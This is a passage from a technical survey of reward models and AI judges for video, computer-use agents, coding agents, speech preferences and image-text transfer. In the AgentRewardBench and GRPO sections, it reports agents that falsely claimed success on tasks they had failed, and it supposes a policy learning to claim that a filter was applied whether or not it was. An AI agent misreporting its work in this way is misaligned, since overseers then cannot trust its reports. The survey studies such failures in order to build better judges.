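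With a fixed number of frames, the gaps between them grow with the length of the video. If a model takes 32 frames from an hour of video, they are nearly two minutes apart, and the chance of catching the salting falls below 3%. To be certain of catching it, the model would need a frame every three seconds, or 1,200 frames and about 690,000 tokens. Even then, one frame may not be enough, because a still picture of a hand on a cup doesn't show whether the person is picking it up or putting it down. Models that rate generated video also sample frames, but from much shorter clips. Those in *IsoVRBench* (2026) take 6 to 48 frames from a 5.1-second clip.

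### Searching for the deciding frames

A program can search a video for the frames relevant to a question instead of sampling frames at even intervals. *Re-thinking Temporal Search for Long-Form Video Understanding* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LV-Haystack, a test of this skill in which people marked the smallest set of frames needed to answer each question. One part has 342 questions about videos that average 14 minutes and 19,100 frames, and each question needs an average of 1.5 frames.

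Their search method, T*, turns the problem into one of finding objects in pictures:

1. A vision-language model reads the question, looks at a few evenly spaced frames, and lists objects to search for. For "What did I put in the black dustbin?", it lists the dustbin and also things likely to be near it, such as furniture.
2. The program samples some frames and arranges them in a grid, like a contact sheet. An object detector searches the grid for the listed objects.
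3. The program samples more densely around the moments where the detector found something. It repeats the search until it has found every target or used up its budget.

In *TimeSearch-R*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to search a video itself. The model starts with a preview. As it reasons, it can request up to eight frames at a time from any part of the video, with a description of the content to find.

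The table shows results on the 342 questions. A selected frame counts as correct if it lies within five seconds of a marked one. Recall is the share of marked frames that the method found, and precision is the share of selected frames that were correct. The F1 score combines the two.

| Method | Frames selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 8 | 1.4% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
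| Even spacing | 32 | 1.4% | 24.9% | 2.7% |
| T* | 8 | 1.6% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| T* | 32 | 1.7% | 28.2% | 3.1% |
| TimeSearch-R | 8.8 on average | 5.4% | 22.3% | 8.1% |

The F1 scores understate how well the methods find the marked frames. If a question has one marked frame and a method finds it with one of 32 picks, recall is 100% but precision is only 3%, so F1 is 6%. Recall is more informative here. TimeSearch-R found nearly as many of the marked frames with 9 picks as even spacing did with 32, though it still missed more than three quarters of them. Some of those misses do no harm, because an unmarked frame a minute later may show the same object, such as a dustbin, just as clearly.

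T* barely improved recall but did improve answers. On videos of 15 to 60 minutes, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 47.1% to 51.9% with eight frames and from 50.5% to 53.1% with 32 frames. Using more frames helped more than T* did, as GPT-4o's published score with 256 frames is 61.6%. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that T* assumes a few frames are enough and that it ignores sound and subtitles.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would give TimeSearch-R full reward for a lucky guess, so Pan and colleagues make the model answer a second time using only the frames it found. A response earns one point for the right format, one for a correct answer, and one more if the second answer is also correct. A model that guesses from the question's wording could still guess right twice, so the researchers also removed training questions the model could answer from four evenly spaced frames. *From Label Priors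 to Task Evidence* (2026) trains a small frame selector by measuring how much the selected frames raise the probability of the correct answer. The selector also works with vision-language models other than the one used in training.

These experiments tested question answering, not preference judgments. A reward model would need to search for more evidence, because two responses can disagree about details that aren't in the question. It would have to start its search from the claims in the responses.

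### How well reward models judge video

*VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 reward models and AI judges on 1,563 preference pairs about 1,482 videos, covering perception, knowledge, reasoning and safety. For long descriptions, three annotators compared the responses, and the researchers dropped ties and pairs without a majority. For short questions, the researchers paired the known answer with a wrong one, without human annotators. For knowledge and reasoning, three annotators checked the reasoning behind each correct answer, and the researchers dropped the pair if any annotator found a serious flaw. They also removed any question, except open-ended ones, that a strong model could answer without the video.

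Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate at 63.6%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 63.2% and LLaVA-Critic-72B, an open model trained to evaluate responses, at 63.0%. GPT-4o scored 57.0%. On the short perception questions, even Gemini scored only 55.9%.

More frames helped some models. LLaVA-Critic-72B's accuracy rose from 52.0% with one frame to 63.0% with 64, while MM-RLHF-Reward's fell slightly. Since 60% of the videos last a minute or less, 64 frames give the models about one frame per second or more for most videos. Missing frames therefore can't explain most of the remaining errors, and the models often misjudged relevant frames that they had.

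This benchmark barely covers long video. Zhang and colleagues excluded videos over ten minutes, and only 6.9% of those they kept last more than five. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) also criticizes the benchmark because its responses average only 104 tokens and each model judges a pair once, so a preference for one position can decide the verdict. The paper introduces a successor that uses responses averaging 1,143 tokens and takes a majority vote over several judgments.

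### Judging the outcome or each step

An agent that operates a computer looks at the screen, takes an action such as a click, and repeats this until it decides it has finished. Its trajectory is the record of those screens and actions, usually with the agent's written reasoning. An outcome reward is a single judgment of the whole trajectory, while step rewards score individual actions.

In one recorded case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right box and put it in the cart, but stopped without buying it. The outcome was a failure, although almost every step was correct. Training on the outcome alone makes the correct steps less likely along with the mistake. Rewarding each step separately avoids this, and *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses step rewards to adjust how strongly training reinforces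 each action.

*CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark from the Youtu-Agent Team, defines a correct step as one that raises the probability of success:

P(success | after the step) > P(success | before the step)

Annotators must estimate these probabilities because nobody can observe them. *StainFlow* (2026) points out that it may not be clear an action was useful until a later screen, and that successful trajectories also contain pointless actions. CUARewardBench mostly leaves out pointless actions because annotators could not identify them reliably. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an automatic judge consistently agreed with human labels less on the process than on the outcome.

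### Compressing a history before scoring it

A 25-step trajectory can contain 25 screenshots and the full text of 25 web pages, but most judges receive much less. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of shortening the record. One existing judge receives the agent's reasoning and actions plus the final screen. Another, NNetNav, receives a language model's summary of the changes from each page to the next. The paper's own judge receives the reasoning, the actions, and the final page as either a screenshot or structured text.

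NNetNav's judge, which uses summaries, did worst. Only 52.5% of the trajectories it accepted had really succeeded, compared with 69.8% for the researchers' judge using GPT-4o and the text version. The two judges also use different language models, so the summaries may not be the only reason for the gap. In a cleaner test that used GPT-4o mini throughout, adding information didn't reliably help. The share of accepted trajectories that had really succeeded was 64.5% with the final screenshot, 61.5% with the text version, 62.1% with both and 60.7% with neither.

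A shortened record relies heavily on the agent's own account, which can be wrong. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column, but opened one from the first row and wrote that it was the right one. A judge without the screenshot accepted this. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. The final screen doesn't show everything either. For example, an agent may have ordered two unwanted products along the way.

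Another approach is to decide what to look for before shortening the record. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) writes success criteria for each task, then judges a selected part of the trajectory against them.

### How accurate are the judges?

AgentRewardBench has 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models, covering 351 tasks on shopping sites, forums, office software and the open web. Six researchers who study web agents labeled each trajectory for success, side effects and repeated actions. A second annotator checked one agent's trajectories on one group of tasks and agreed with the original success labels 89.3% of the time.

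None of the 12 AI judges reached 70% precision, the share of accepted trajectories that had succeeded. The best, using GPT-4o, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall, so it accepted most of the real successes but also many failures. Hand-written rules for each task accepted fewer failures but missed more of the real successes, with 83.8% precision and 55.9% recall. For example, when a user asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, the rules required exactly "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that gave this answer.

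These errors can change which agent looks better. On one group of tasks, an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL scored higher under the rules than one based on GPT-4o, 29.5% to 25.6%, but the experts scored the GPT-4o agent higher, 42.3% to 33.3%. The judges were even worse at detecting side effects. When GPT-4o mini reported one, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

The human labels also contain errors. For *The Art of Building Verifiers*, an expert rechecked 30 trajectories that AgentRewardBench labels as successful and rejected eight. In one of the eight, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot and chose one with a mobile screenshot. With such a small sample, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%, but the result suggests that some of the judges' verdicts counted as mistakes were correct.

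CUARewardBench covers desktop software, such as spreadsheets and image editors. Human annotators labeled 346 individual steps and 272 trajectories by seven agents. The best single judge, the open model GLM-4.5V, had 82.9% precision and 77.0% recall on outcomes, but only 69.5% precision and 66.1% recall on steps.

Precision depends on how often the agent succeeds, so the higher precision on outcomes doesn't mean that desktop tasks are easier to judge. The Youtu-Agent Team chose roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, and GLM-4.5V wrongly accepted 16.5% of the failures. If an agent succeeded on only a quarter of its tasks, the same error rates would give a precision of about 61%.

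Of the 53 errors the team examined, the most common cause was faulty reasoning (19 cases), followed by misread screenshots (16). In one misread screenshot, an agent that had to strike through a line of text left out the last few characters, and the judge missed the mistake. The screenshots lacked the evidence in only one case, a task to compress an image to under 600 KB, where no screen showed the file size.

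### Why a false success does more harm than a missed one

Developers often use a judge to select successful trajectories and then train the policy to imitate them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and 300 succeed. A judge with 70% precision and 83% recall accepts 249 successes and 107 failures, and the policy learns to imitate all 356. Rules with 84% precision and 56% recall accept 168 successes and 32 failures. Developers can make up for missed successes by running more attempts, which takes more computing time, but this doesn't remove the failures that were accepted. With about 1,500 attempts, the rules would accept as many successes as the judge did with 1,000, and fewer than 50 failures.

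In reinforcement learning, accepting a failure also does more harm than missing a success when successes are rare. If a GRPO group contains eight failed attempts at one task and the judge rejects them all, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing. If the judge wrongly accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so training strongly reinforces a failure. If one of the eight attempts succeeds but the judge misses it, the rewards are again all zero, so the policy doesn't learn from the success but isn't trained toward a failure either. Missing one of several successes in a group does some harm, because training then makes the missed one less likely.

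*Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the two errors differ so much. Let ρ⁺ be the share of failures that a judge accepts and ρ⁻ the share of successes it rejects. The average reward is 1 − ρ⁻ for a success and ρ⁺ for a failure, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Once the algorithm subtracts the group average, only this gap matters, and both error rates shrink it equally. But when most attempts fail, equal rates produce more false acceptances than missed successes. If 10 of 100 attempts succeed and both rates are 20%, the judge misses 2 successes and accepts 18 failures. The more serious danger is that the formula treats the rates as fixed. If the policy learns to write "the filter is now applied" whether or not it is, ρ⁺ will rise during training.

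### Combining judges and checking the final state

Developers can reduce false successes by accepting a verdict only when several judges agree. The Youtu-Agent Team collected three verdicts, two from one model with different prompts and one from a second model. Under its unanimous rule, a trajectory or step gets a label only if all three verdicts match.

| Judges | Outcome precision | Outcome recall | Step precision | Step recall |
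|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V alone | 82.9% | 77.0% | 69.5% | 66.1% |
| Majority of three | 81.6% | 86.3% | 68.4% | 78.6% |
| Unanimous three | 89.8% | 56.8% | 81.7% | 48.9% |

A majority vote found more successes but did not make acceptances more reliable. Requiring a unanimous vote did make them more reliable, but left about 35% of the trajectories and 55% of the steps without a label. The discarded cases are probably the difficult ones, from which a policy might have learned the most. The team did not test the method in training.

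A script can also inspect the computer itself after the agent finishes, for example by opening the saved file or reading a setting. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) audited such scripts on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, and found no false successes among the trajectories they accepted. Among the rejected trajectories, one annotator identified 37 real successes and another identified 35, with 34 in common. The scripts had usually not allowed for another valid way of doing the task, or the instructions were ambiguous.

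State checks catch failures that look right on the screen, such as a setting that the agent changed but never saved. But someone has to write a check for each task, which *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) rejects as infeasible for a large and varied set of tasks. An AI judge can look at the final screen instead. In *ANCHOR* (2026), such a judge agreed with people on 87 of 100 trajectories. A judge could also inspect the system itself. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) provides 321 trajectories for testing this approach. Researchers replayed each one three times to make sure it ended in a stable state.

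An agent can fail a check because the checker missed its success or because the task itself is broken, as when its reference answer is outdated. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) separates these cases from real failures.

### Scoring a coding agent's entire history

Coding agents work mostly in text, so a reward model can read everything they did if its context window is long enough. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on about 100,000 trajectories, which they labeled without human annotators by running software tests on the agent's final code. The model reads a trajectory and estimates the probability that the agent solved the problem.

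With a context window of 32,000 tokens, the model could score only 12.5% of test trajectories, because the rest were too long. With 128,000 tokens it could score 99.5%. When the model chose the best of 32 attempts at each of 500 programming problems, the chosen attempts solved 67.4% of the problems with the 32,000-token window, 73.0% with 128,000 tokens, and 74.4% with 256,000.

For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues combined the model's score, which lies between 0 and 1, with the test result:

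- The tests pass: reward = 1 + score
- The tests fail: reward = score
- The agent doesn't finish: reward = score − 0.5

The tests decide which attempts count as successes, and the score ranks attempts with the same test result. A failed attempt with a score of 0.9 therefore earns less than a passing one with a score of 0.1. The policy trained this way solved 54.8% of the 500 problems, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone, a difference of 15 problems.

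A reward model whose scores are unreliable as probabilities can make a policy worse. The researchers also trained a policy on the scores of a weaker reward model, which had learned from only 5,000 trajectories. This reward model was worse at separating solved attempts from failed ones, and its scores were less accurate as probabilities. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, the resulting policy scored 15.0%, compared with 30.0% for the policy trained on test results alone.

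## Do people prefer the same response when they hear it as when they read it?

Developers often build training data for voice assistants by converting written responses to audio with text-to-speech software. This assumes that people prefer the same responses whether they read or hear them. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested that assumption in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. Given identical wording, readers and listeners chose the same winner for only 53 of 100 prompts, when chance alone would produce about 50 matches. Hearing the responses may not explain the low agreement, because two groups of readers might not have agreed much more often.

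### One hundred prompts, two groups

The prompts came from PRISM, a public collection of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. The researchers took 100 exchanges with two responses each and made sure a quarter of them had responses of very different lengths. They turned the responses into speech with Kokoro, an open text-to-speech model, using one neutral female voice, and checked the clips for mispronunciations.

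The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States and kept the 94 who passed an attention check, 48 readers and 46 listeners. Each participant judged up to 20 pairs, so each response received about nine ratings as text and about nine as audio. Both groups read the earlier conversation, then received the two responses one after the other. Listeners had to play each clip to the end at least once. Participants rated each response from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then named a favorite or declared a tie.

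Nobody judged the same pair of responses in both text and audio, so the study compares groups rather than one person's choices. The researchers averaged each group's ratings of each response and treated the one with the higher average as the group's preference, however small the difference.

### How many raters a reliable score needs

The study measures reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the responses themselves. The rest comes from raters' different standards and from noise. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

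R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For listeners, r is 0.312, so three of them would reach 3 × 0.312 / (1 + 2 × 0.312), or about 0.58.

| Raters per response | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| About 9 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Broukhim and colleagues found no significant difference in reliability between listeners and readers. They describe reliability as moderate for groups of three raters and good for groups of nine. The usual cutoffs are 0.5 for moderate and 0.75 for good, and the values for readers in the paper's table fall just below them. The paper also gives slightly higher estimates of reliability for a single rater, 0.33 for a listener and 0.30 for a reader, which would put both groups of readers above the cutoffs.

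Collecting judgments from listeners costs more because they take longer. Listeners took 136 seconds per trial on average and readers took 79, although both groups found the task about equally difficult. At the study's pay of $12 an hour, nine judgments of one pair cost about $4.10 from listeners and $2.40 from readers. AI judges could help decide which pairs to spend that money on. People tended to agree more with each other when GPT-4o rated two responses far apart, and two newer models showed the same pattern. The correlations were modest, between 0.23 and 0.40.

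### Would two groups of readers agree more often?

Noise lowers the agreement between any two groups, so the 53% needs a comparison. For normally distributed scores, two groups should pick the same winner at a rate of

1/2 + arcsin(R)/π

where R is the reliability of the difference between the two responses' average ratings. If that difference were as reliable as the ratings themselves, two groups of nine readers would agree about 76% of the time, and 53% would point to a large effect of hearing.

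But the difference between two answers' ratings can be much less reliable than the ratings themselves. The figures in the table cover all 200 responses, and raters may agree mainly about which questions got good answers. To agree on a winner, they have to agree about the gap between two answers to the same question, which is often small.

For 30 of the prompts, Broukhim and colleagues repeatedly split the readers and the listeners into random halves and measured how often the two halves of each group picked the same winner. The readers' halves agreed 54.3% of the time, with a 95% interval from 43% to 67%, and the listeners' halves agreed 56.4% of the time. Each half had only four or five raters per response, so full groups would agree more often. Working back through the two formulas gives about 58% agreement between two full groups of readers and 61% for listeners.

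With 100 prompts, an observed agreement rate of 53% is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 63%. Readers and listeners may therefore agree about as often as two groups of readers would. Under the paper's rule, the agreement rate is evidence of a real difference only if it falls below the split-half interval, and 53% does not.

The 30 prompts may make readers look less consistent than they are. A single reader's reliability was 0.09 on these prompts, compared with 0.24 on all 100, so two groups of readers would probably agree more often on the full set. Even on the full set, a single rater picked the whole group's winner only about 60% of the time, even though the group's average included that rater's own score.

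Agreement between readers and listeners rose steadily as the researchers limited the comparison to prompts on which both groups had a clearer favorite, although fewer prompts qualified. Noise would produce this pattern because it easily reverses near-ties. A real effect of hearing would also produce it if the effect were strong enough to change close choices but not lopsided ones.

The individual ratings give better evidence of a real effect. For each trial, the researchers subtracted one response's rating from the other's and tested whether hearing the responses changed the difference. On average, it barely did. But a statistical model fit the data significantly better when the effect of hearing was allowed to vary by prompt. The effect had a standard deviation of about 13 points across prompts, so for roughly a third of them, hearing would shift the preference by more than 13 points in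 either direction. That is enough to reverse many close choices, but the study can't establish how many.

### What listeners weigh differently

The largest reversal came from a request for an interesting fact about fish. One response gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers preferred the response with three facts, by 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred the one with a single fact, by 91 to 58. One listener complained that the longer response "went off course".

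Another response recommended something to watch and then began inventing the rest of the conversation. Readers rated it slightly above its rival, at 68 to 66, but listeners rated it far below, at 34 to 75. Listeners can't skip the invented text as readers can. This example and the previous one are two of the three largest disagreements among 100 prompts, and each average comes from about nine ratings, so chance probably makes the gaps look larger than they are.

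Both listeners and readers rated longer responses higher, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Listeners can't see how long a response is or skim it, which may make length less impressive to them. In their written explanations, listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often than readers did, and "detail" less often.

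Listeners also chose a favorite with a smaller gap between their two ratings. The gap averaged 27.9 points (median 20) for listeners, compared with 41.7 points (median 34) for readers. If a developer converted ratings into preference pairs and treated any gap under 25 points as a tie, a choice with the median gap would count as a tie for listeners but not for readers.

Both groups rated whichever response came second about 2.6 points higher. Developers can reduce this effect for text by showing the responses side by side, but audio studies have to vary the order instead. In 23% of audio trials, the listener went back to the first clip after hearing the second.

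### Other voices and a spoken conversation

The main study used one voice and showed the earlier conversation as text. In follow-up tests with new listeners, Broukhim and colleagues changed the voice for one set of 30 prompts and played the earlier conversation aloud for another. The table shows the average rating gap when participants chose a winner. The two sets contain different prompts, so the gaps can be compared only within a set.

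| Prompt set | How participants got the response | Raters | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices | Read | 46 | 41.4 |
| Voices | Original voice | 46 | 29.3 |
| Voices | Male Kokoro voice | 15 | 28.1 |
| Voices | Chatterbox, with the most varied pitch | 16 | 36.7 |
| Voices | Female Qwen3-TTS voice | 17 | 26.1 |
| Conversation | Read | 46 | 31.9 |
| Conversation | Heard, after reading the conversation | 46 | 19.0 |
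| Conversation | Heard, with the conversation in one voice | 22 | 16.5 |
| Conversation | Heard, with the conversation in two voices | 23 | 29.1 |

Two of the three new voices produced gaps similar to the original voice's. The gap for the third, Chatterbox, fell between those for the original voice and for reading, and the test was too small to tell whether it differs from either. When each speaker had a separate voice, the listeners' gap was close to the readers'. This set-up is also the most like a real spoken exchange, so the smaller gaps in the main study may come partly from mixing a written conversation with spoken responses.

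The one-voice result is doubtful because 10 of the 22 raters hardly varied their ratings. The one-voice and two-voice groups heard identical responses but chose the same winner for only half of the 30 prompts. Inattentive raters may explain some of this disagreement, but it again shows that agreement can be low even when the medium stays the same.

### Responses written for the ear

Language models wrote the PRISM responses for readers, and a synthetic voice read them aloud without the hesitations and emotional tone of natural speech. The experiment therefore tests the common shortcut of converting written data to speech, and its results may not hold for responses composed for speech. The researchers also left out offensive material and refusals.

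*Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) examines what makes written responses unsuitable for speech. Three annotators judged GPT-4's response to each of 80 prompts that someone might plausibly ask a voice assistant. They did both reading and listening tasks, in random order, and scored responses from 0 to 2.

| Criterion | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
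| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Only the last three differences are statistically significant. Listeners who marked a response down for length or information nearly always found it too long or too dense. Correctness labels may therefore carry over from text to speech better than overall preferences, though a difference would be hard to detect in scores this close to the maximum. The annotators rated one response at a time, so the results don't show how often hearing responses instead of reading them would change which one people prefer.

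Cho and colleagues collected SpeechPref, more than 20,000 preference pairs labeled by people who heard the responses but could not read them. To get responses that varied in how well they suited speech, they prompted several models with a range of instructions. The instructions went from a plain request to act as a voice assistant to detailed rules, based on radio practice, that called for simple words, short answers and no lists or parentheses.

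They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the pairs with DPO, using the radio rules and sample answers as well. Listeners liked the new responses at least as much as the original model's about three quarters of the time. One model's responses shrank from an average of 211 words to 96. The other's grew from 45 to 51 but became much easier to read. When this second model lost to GPT-4, it had sometimes skipped the answer and gone straight to a follow-up question, or answered too briefly. Asked which nation had once ruled Goa, it said only "Portugal", and the listener preferred GPT-4's fuller answer. So listeners want enough information, which a reward for brevity alone would not account for.

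A reward model trained on SpeechPref ranked the versions in roughly the same order as people did, but it exaggerated the advantage of DPO over instructions alone. Cho and colleagues also didn't train a model on the same pairs with readers' labels, so although their results show that listeners' labels help, we can't tell how much worse readers' labels would have been.

*Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reuses SpeechPref, translated into Japanese, which assumes that English-speaking listeners' choices also hold in Japanese. It tests models on both written-style and speech-style answers to detect any loss of general ability.

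### Delivery, pictures and video

None of these experiments covers preferences about how a response sounds, such as its pace or intonation. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) screened about 500 papers for *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio. Half of those dealt with emotion, mostly recognizing it in speech. In one of the newer projects, reinforcement learning made a speech generator talk more slowly and clearly but less naturally. Readers can't penalize the unnatural speech in their labels, because the transcript would look the same either way.

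The review also reports that annotators agreed on 60% of music comparisons and 75% of text summary comparisons. These comparisons differ in task as well as medium, so the figures don't isolate the effect of listening.

An equally clean experiment is hard to design for pictures. A program can read a text aloud without changing a word, but a written description of a picture always leaves something out, so people who judge the description are judging different content. Video allows closer comparisons, for example between people who watch a clip with its soundtrack and those who watch it with subtitles. In their 2025 review, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly describe direct comparisons of preferences between media as rare. The nearest case they include is a study of emotion recognition that combined labels from speech and video and found that each contributed information the other lacked.

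## Can a reward model trained on text judge images, video and sound?

Text training only partly prepares a reward model to judge images, video and sound. Training on text preferences makes the model better at judging written answers about pictures, videos and recordings, but it is much less effective at teaching the model to check those answers against the picture. Text preferences alone barely improve its judgment of generated images.

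Text preference data is plentiful, so developers would like to reuse it. Wang, Huo and colleagues drew on a public collection of about a million labeled text examples for MSRL, while RLAIF-V, a widely used image dataset, has 83,000 pairs. To apply text preferences to images, researchers have tried describing the images in words, combining the weights of two models, and training on text before images.

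### Describing the picture in words

The simplest approach is to replace the image with a caption and score the response with a text reward model. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this as a baseline in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*. Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model, used the question to guide its description of each image. Tulu-2.5-RM, a scalar reward model trained on text, then scored each response using the question and the description.

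On VL-RewardBench, the text reward model picked the preferred response 43.8% of the time with the descriptions and 38.9% without them, which is worse than random guessing in both cases. On hallucination pairs, the descriptions raised its accuracy only from 31.4% to 37.8%. It may fall below chance on these pairs because invented details make a response look more complete.

A caption leaves out most of the details in a picture. The captioning model received the question but not the responses, so it couldn't choose details based on where the responses differed. In one benchmark example, two responses describe children playing soccer, and the rejected one adds that goalposts stand ready. If the caption doesn't mention goalposts, the reward model can't determine whether the picture has none or the caption omitted them. It also can't check the caption for mistakes against the picture. A transcript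 of sound keeps the words but loses the tone of voice and the background noise.

Captions work better when the missing information is text. In one part of MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, the question appears only inside the image. When the text reward model chose among eight answers to each question, it was right 23.4% of the time with captions and 21.4% without them. A random choice was right 18.4% of the time.

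### Adding two sets of weights

The main proposal of Li, Lin and colleagues is to merge the two models without further training. Llama-3.2-Vision and Tulu-2.5-RM both started from the same text model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the weights in their language layers correspond one to one. Subtracting the original weights from the trained ones gives a task vector, which records every change that training made:

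τ_vision = θ_vision − θ_base

τ_reward = θ_reward − θ_base

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ_vision + τ_reward)

Here θ is the weights of the layers that the models share, and λ scales the changes to those weights. (The paper omits θ_base from the last formula, but task vectors are changes, so they must be added to the base weights.) Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original model, 0.53 in the vision-language model and 0.46 in the reward model. With λ = 1, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.04 = 0.49. The merged model takes its image encoder from the vision-language model and its scoring head from the reward model.

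*DogeRM* (2024), by the same four researchers, had already merged a text reward model with a fine-tuned language model to add specialist knowledge. For images, the version that did best on VL-RewardBench also used DARE, which randomly drops some of the weight changes from fine-tuning and scales up the rest to reduce interference between the two models.

The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%.

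| Model | General requests | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision as a judge | 33.3% | 38.4% | 56.6% | 42.9% |
| Tulu-2.5-RM | 43.2% | 31.4% | 54.1% | 38.9% |
| Merged model | 49.2% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| Merged model without the image | 44.8% | 38.3% | 58.8% | 44.5% |

The merged model uses the picture, since removing it lowers the overall score by 15.2 points. The score drops by 23.4 points on hallucination pairs but only 2.2 on reasoning pairs, which the model can mostly judge from the text. Comparing the merged model with the two original models makes it look better than it is, because both originals score below chance. The merged model scores less than 10 points above chance.

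In one example, the question is what is still on a tray. One response correctly says two portions of fries, and another says two hot dogs and some fries. Tulu-2.5-RM scored the correct response 0.57 and the false one 1.21, while the merged model scored the correct one higher, at 2.59 to 0.63.

Merging needs no training on image preferences, but choosing its settings does require some image preference data. Li, Lin and colleagues used 400 pairs from RLAIF-V to choose λ and the share of changes to keep. With the best setting, their strongest method judged only 56.5% of those pairs correctly, and with so few pairs, chance could easily determine which setting scores highest.

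The results also depend on the text reward model. With a newer one, Tulu-3-RM, the same method reached 65.4% on VL-RewardBench. But when that merged model chose among eight answers to questions about text in photographs, it was right 36.1% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a random choice and 58.8% for the model merged with Tulu-2.5-RM. The researchers did not train a policy with any of the merged models, so it is unknown how well they would work in reinforcement learning.

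### Training on text before images

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *RoVRM*, trained a reward model on text preferences first and then adapted it to images. This is difficult because people ask different things about images than they do in text conversations, and because a model that has learned to judge text may not apply that skill when the input includes an image. They therefore added an intermediate stage, training the model on image preferences with captions in place of the images.

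RoVRM selected among eight responses from a 7-billion-parameter policy. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 questions graded by GPT-4, the selected responses scored 82.0, compared with 73.6 for those selected by a reward model trained only on image preferences and 66.7 for the policy without selection. Leaving out the text stage lowered the score to 71.3, and leaving out the captions lowered it to 78.0. Human evaluators preferred RoVRM's selection on 27 of the 60 questions and the image-only model's on 12, with 21 ties.

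After training on text, the model performed about as well with 5,000 image preference pairs as the image-only reward model did with 83,000. With no image pairs, the text-trained model did worse, especially in reinforcement learning.

Using more text data did not always help. Wang, Gan and colleagues selected the text pairs that would change the reward model's weights in much the same way as the next stage's data would, and 20,000 selected pairs worked better than 40,000. In a reinforcement learning run, the policy hallucinated in 32.2% of its responses on one benchmark when they used all the data, and in 23.4% when they used selection. Some text preferences evidently conflict with what people want from answers about images.

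### What each stage of MSRL adds

MSRL, from many of the same researchers, extends this approach to a generative reward model that writes out its reasoning. The version described here started from InternVL3.5-8B and went through four steps:

1. **Text.** The model imitates 40,000 written judgments. It then judges 400,000 text pairs in reinforcement learning, with rewards for the right verdict and the right format. The image encoder stays frozen.
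2. **Captions.** GPT-5 writes captions for the images and videos in 20,000 multimodal pairs, and reinforcement learning continues with the captions in their place. Some of the earlier text pairs stay in the mix so that the model keeps its existing skills.
3. **Distillation.** The caption-trained model judges each pair several times from the caption. A program finds the majority verdict and keeps the most confident explanation that supports it. The model then learns to produce both the caption and that explanation from the image or video itself.
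4. **Multimodal data.** The model judges 20,000 pairs with the actual images and videos, again in reinforcement learning.

The table shows the VL-RewardBench scores when Wang, Huo and colleagues left out one step at a time. The last column is the average of the three categories.

| Training | General requests | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal preferences only | 57.2% | 74.5% | 68.2% | 66.6% |
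| All four steps | 75.4% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
| Without text | 62.7% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Without captions | 73.2% | 76.3% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| Without distillation | 72.4% | 75.8% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Without multimodal data | 70.8% | 74.6% | 72.4% | 72.6% |

Text contributes the most, at 7.1 points, compared with 3.3 for multimodal data, 2.5 for distillation and 1.6 for captions. But the text step uses 20 times as many preference pairs as the multimodal step. Removing the text step also removes the written judgments that show the model how to compare two responses. The 7.1 points therefore reflect both the text preferences and much more training in comparing responses.

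The gain from captions may be small because of a problem with the preference labels. MSRL and RoVRM both keep the original label when a caption replaces the picture. If the caption omits the detail that decided the comparison, nothing in the input justifies the label, and the model may learn to predict the label from the wording of the responses.

In this version, the text step added 12.7 points on general requests but only 4.8 on hallucination and 4.0 on reasoning. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the full procedure raised accuracy by 15.1 points on hallucination and 5.8 on general requests, compared with training on multimodal preferences only. This second pattern doesn't fit a simple account in which text teaches what a good answer looks like but not how to examine a picture, though the first would. We can't tell from these results which skills text preferences improve most.

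### Text preferences without any image preferences

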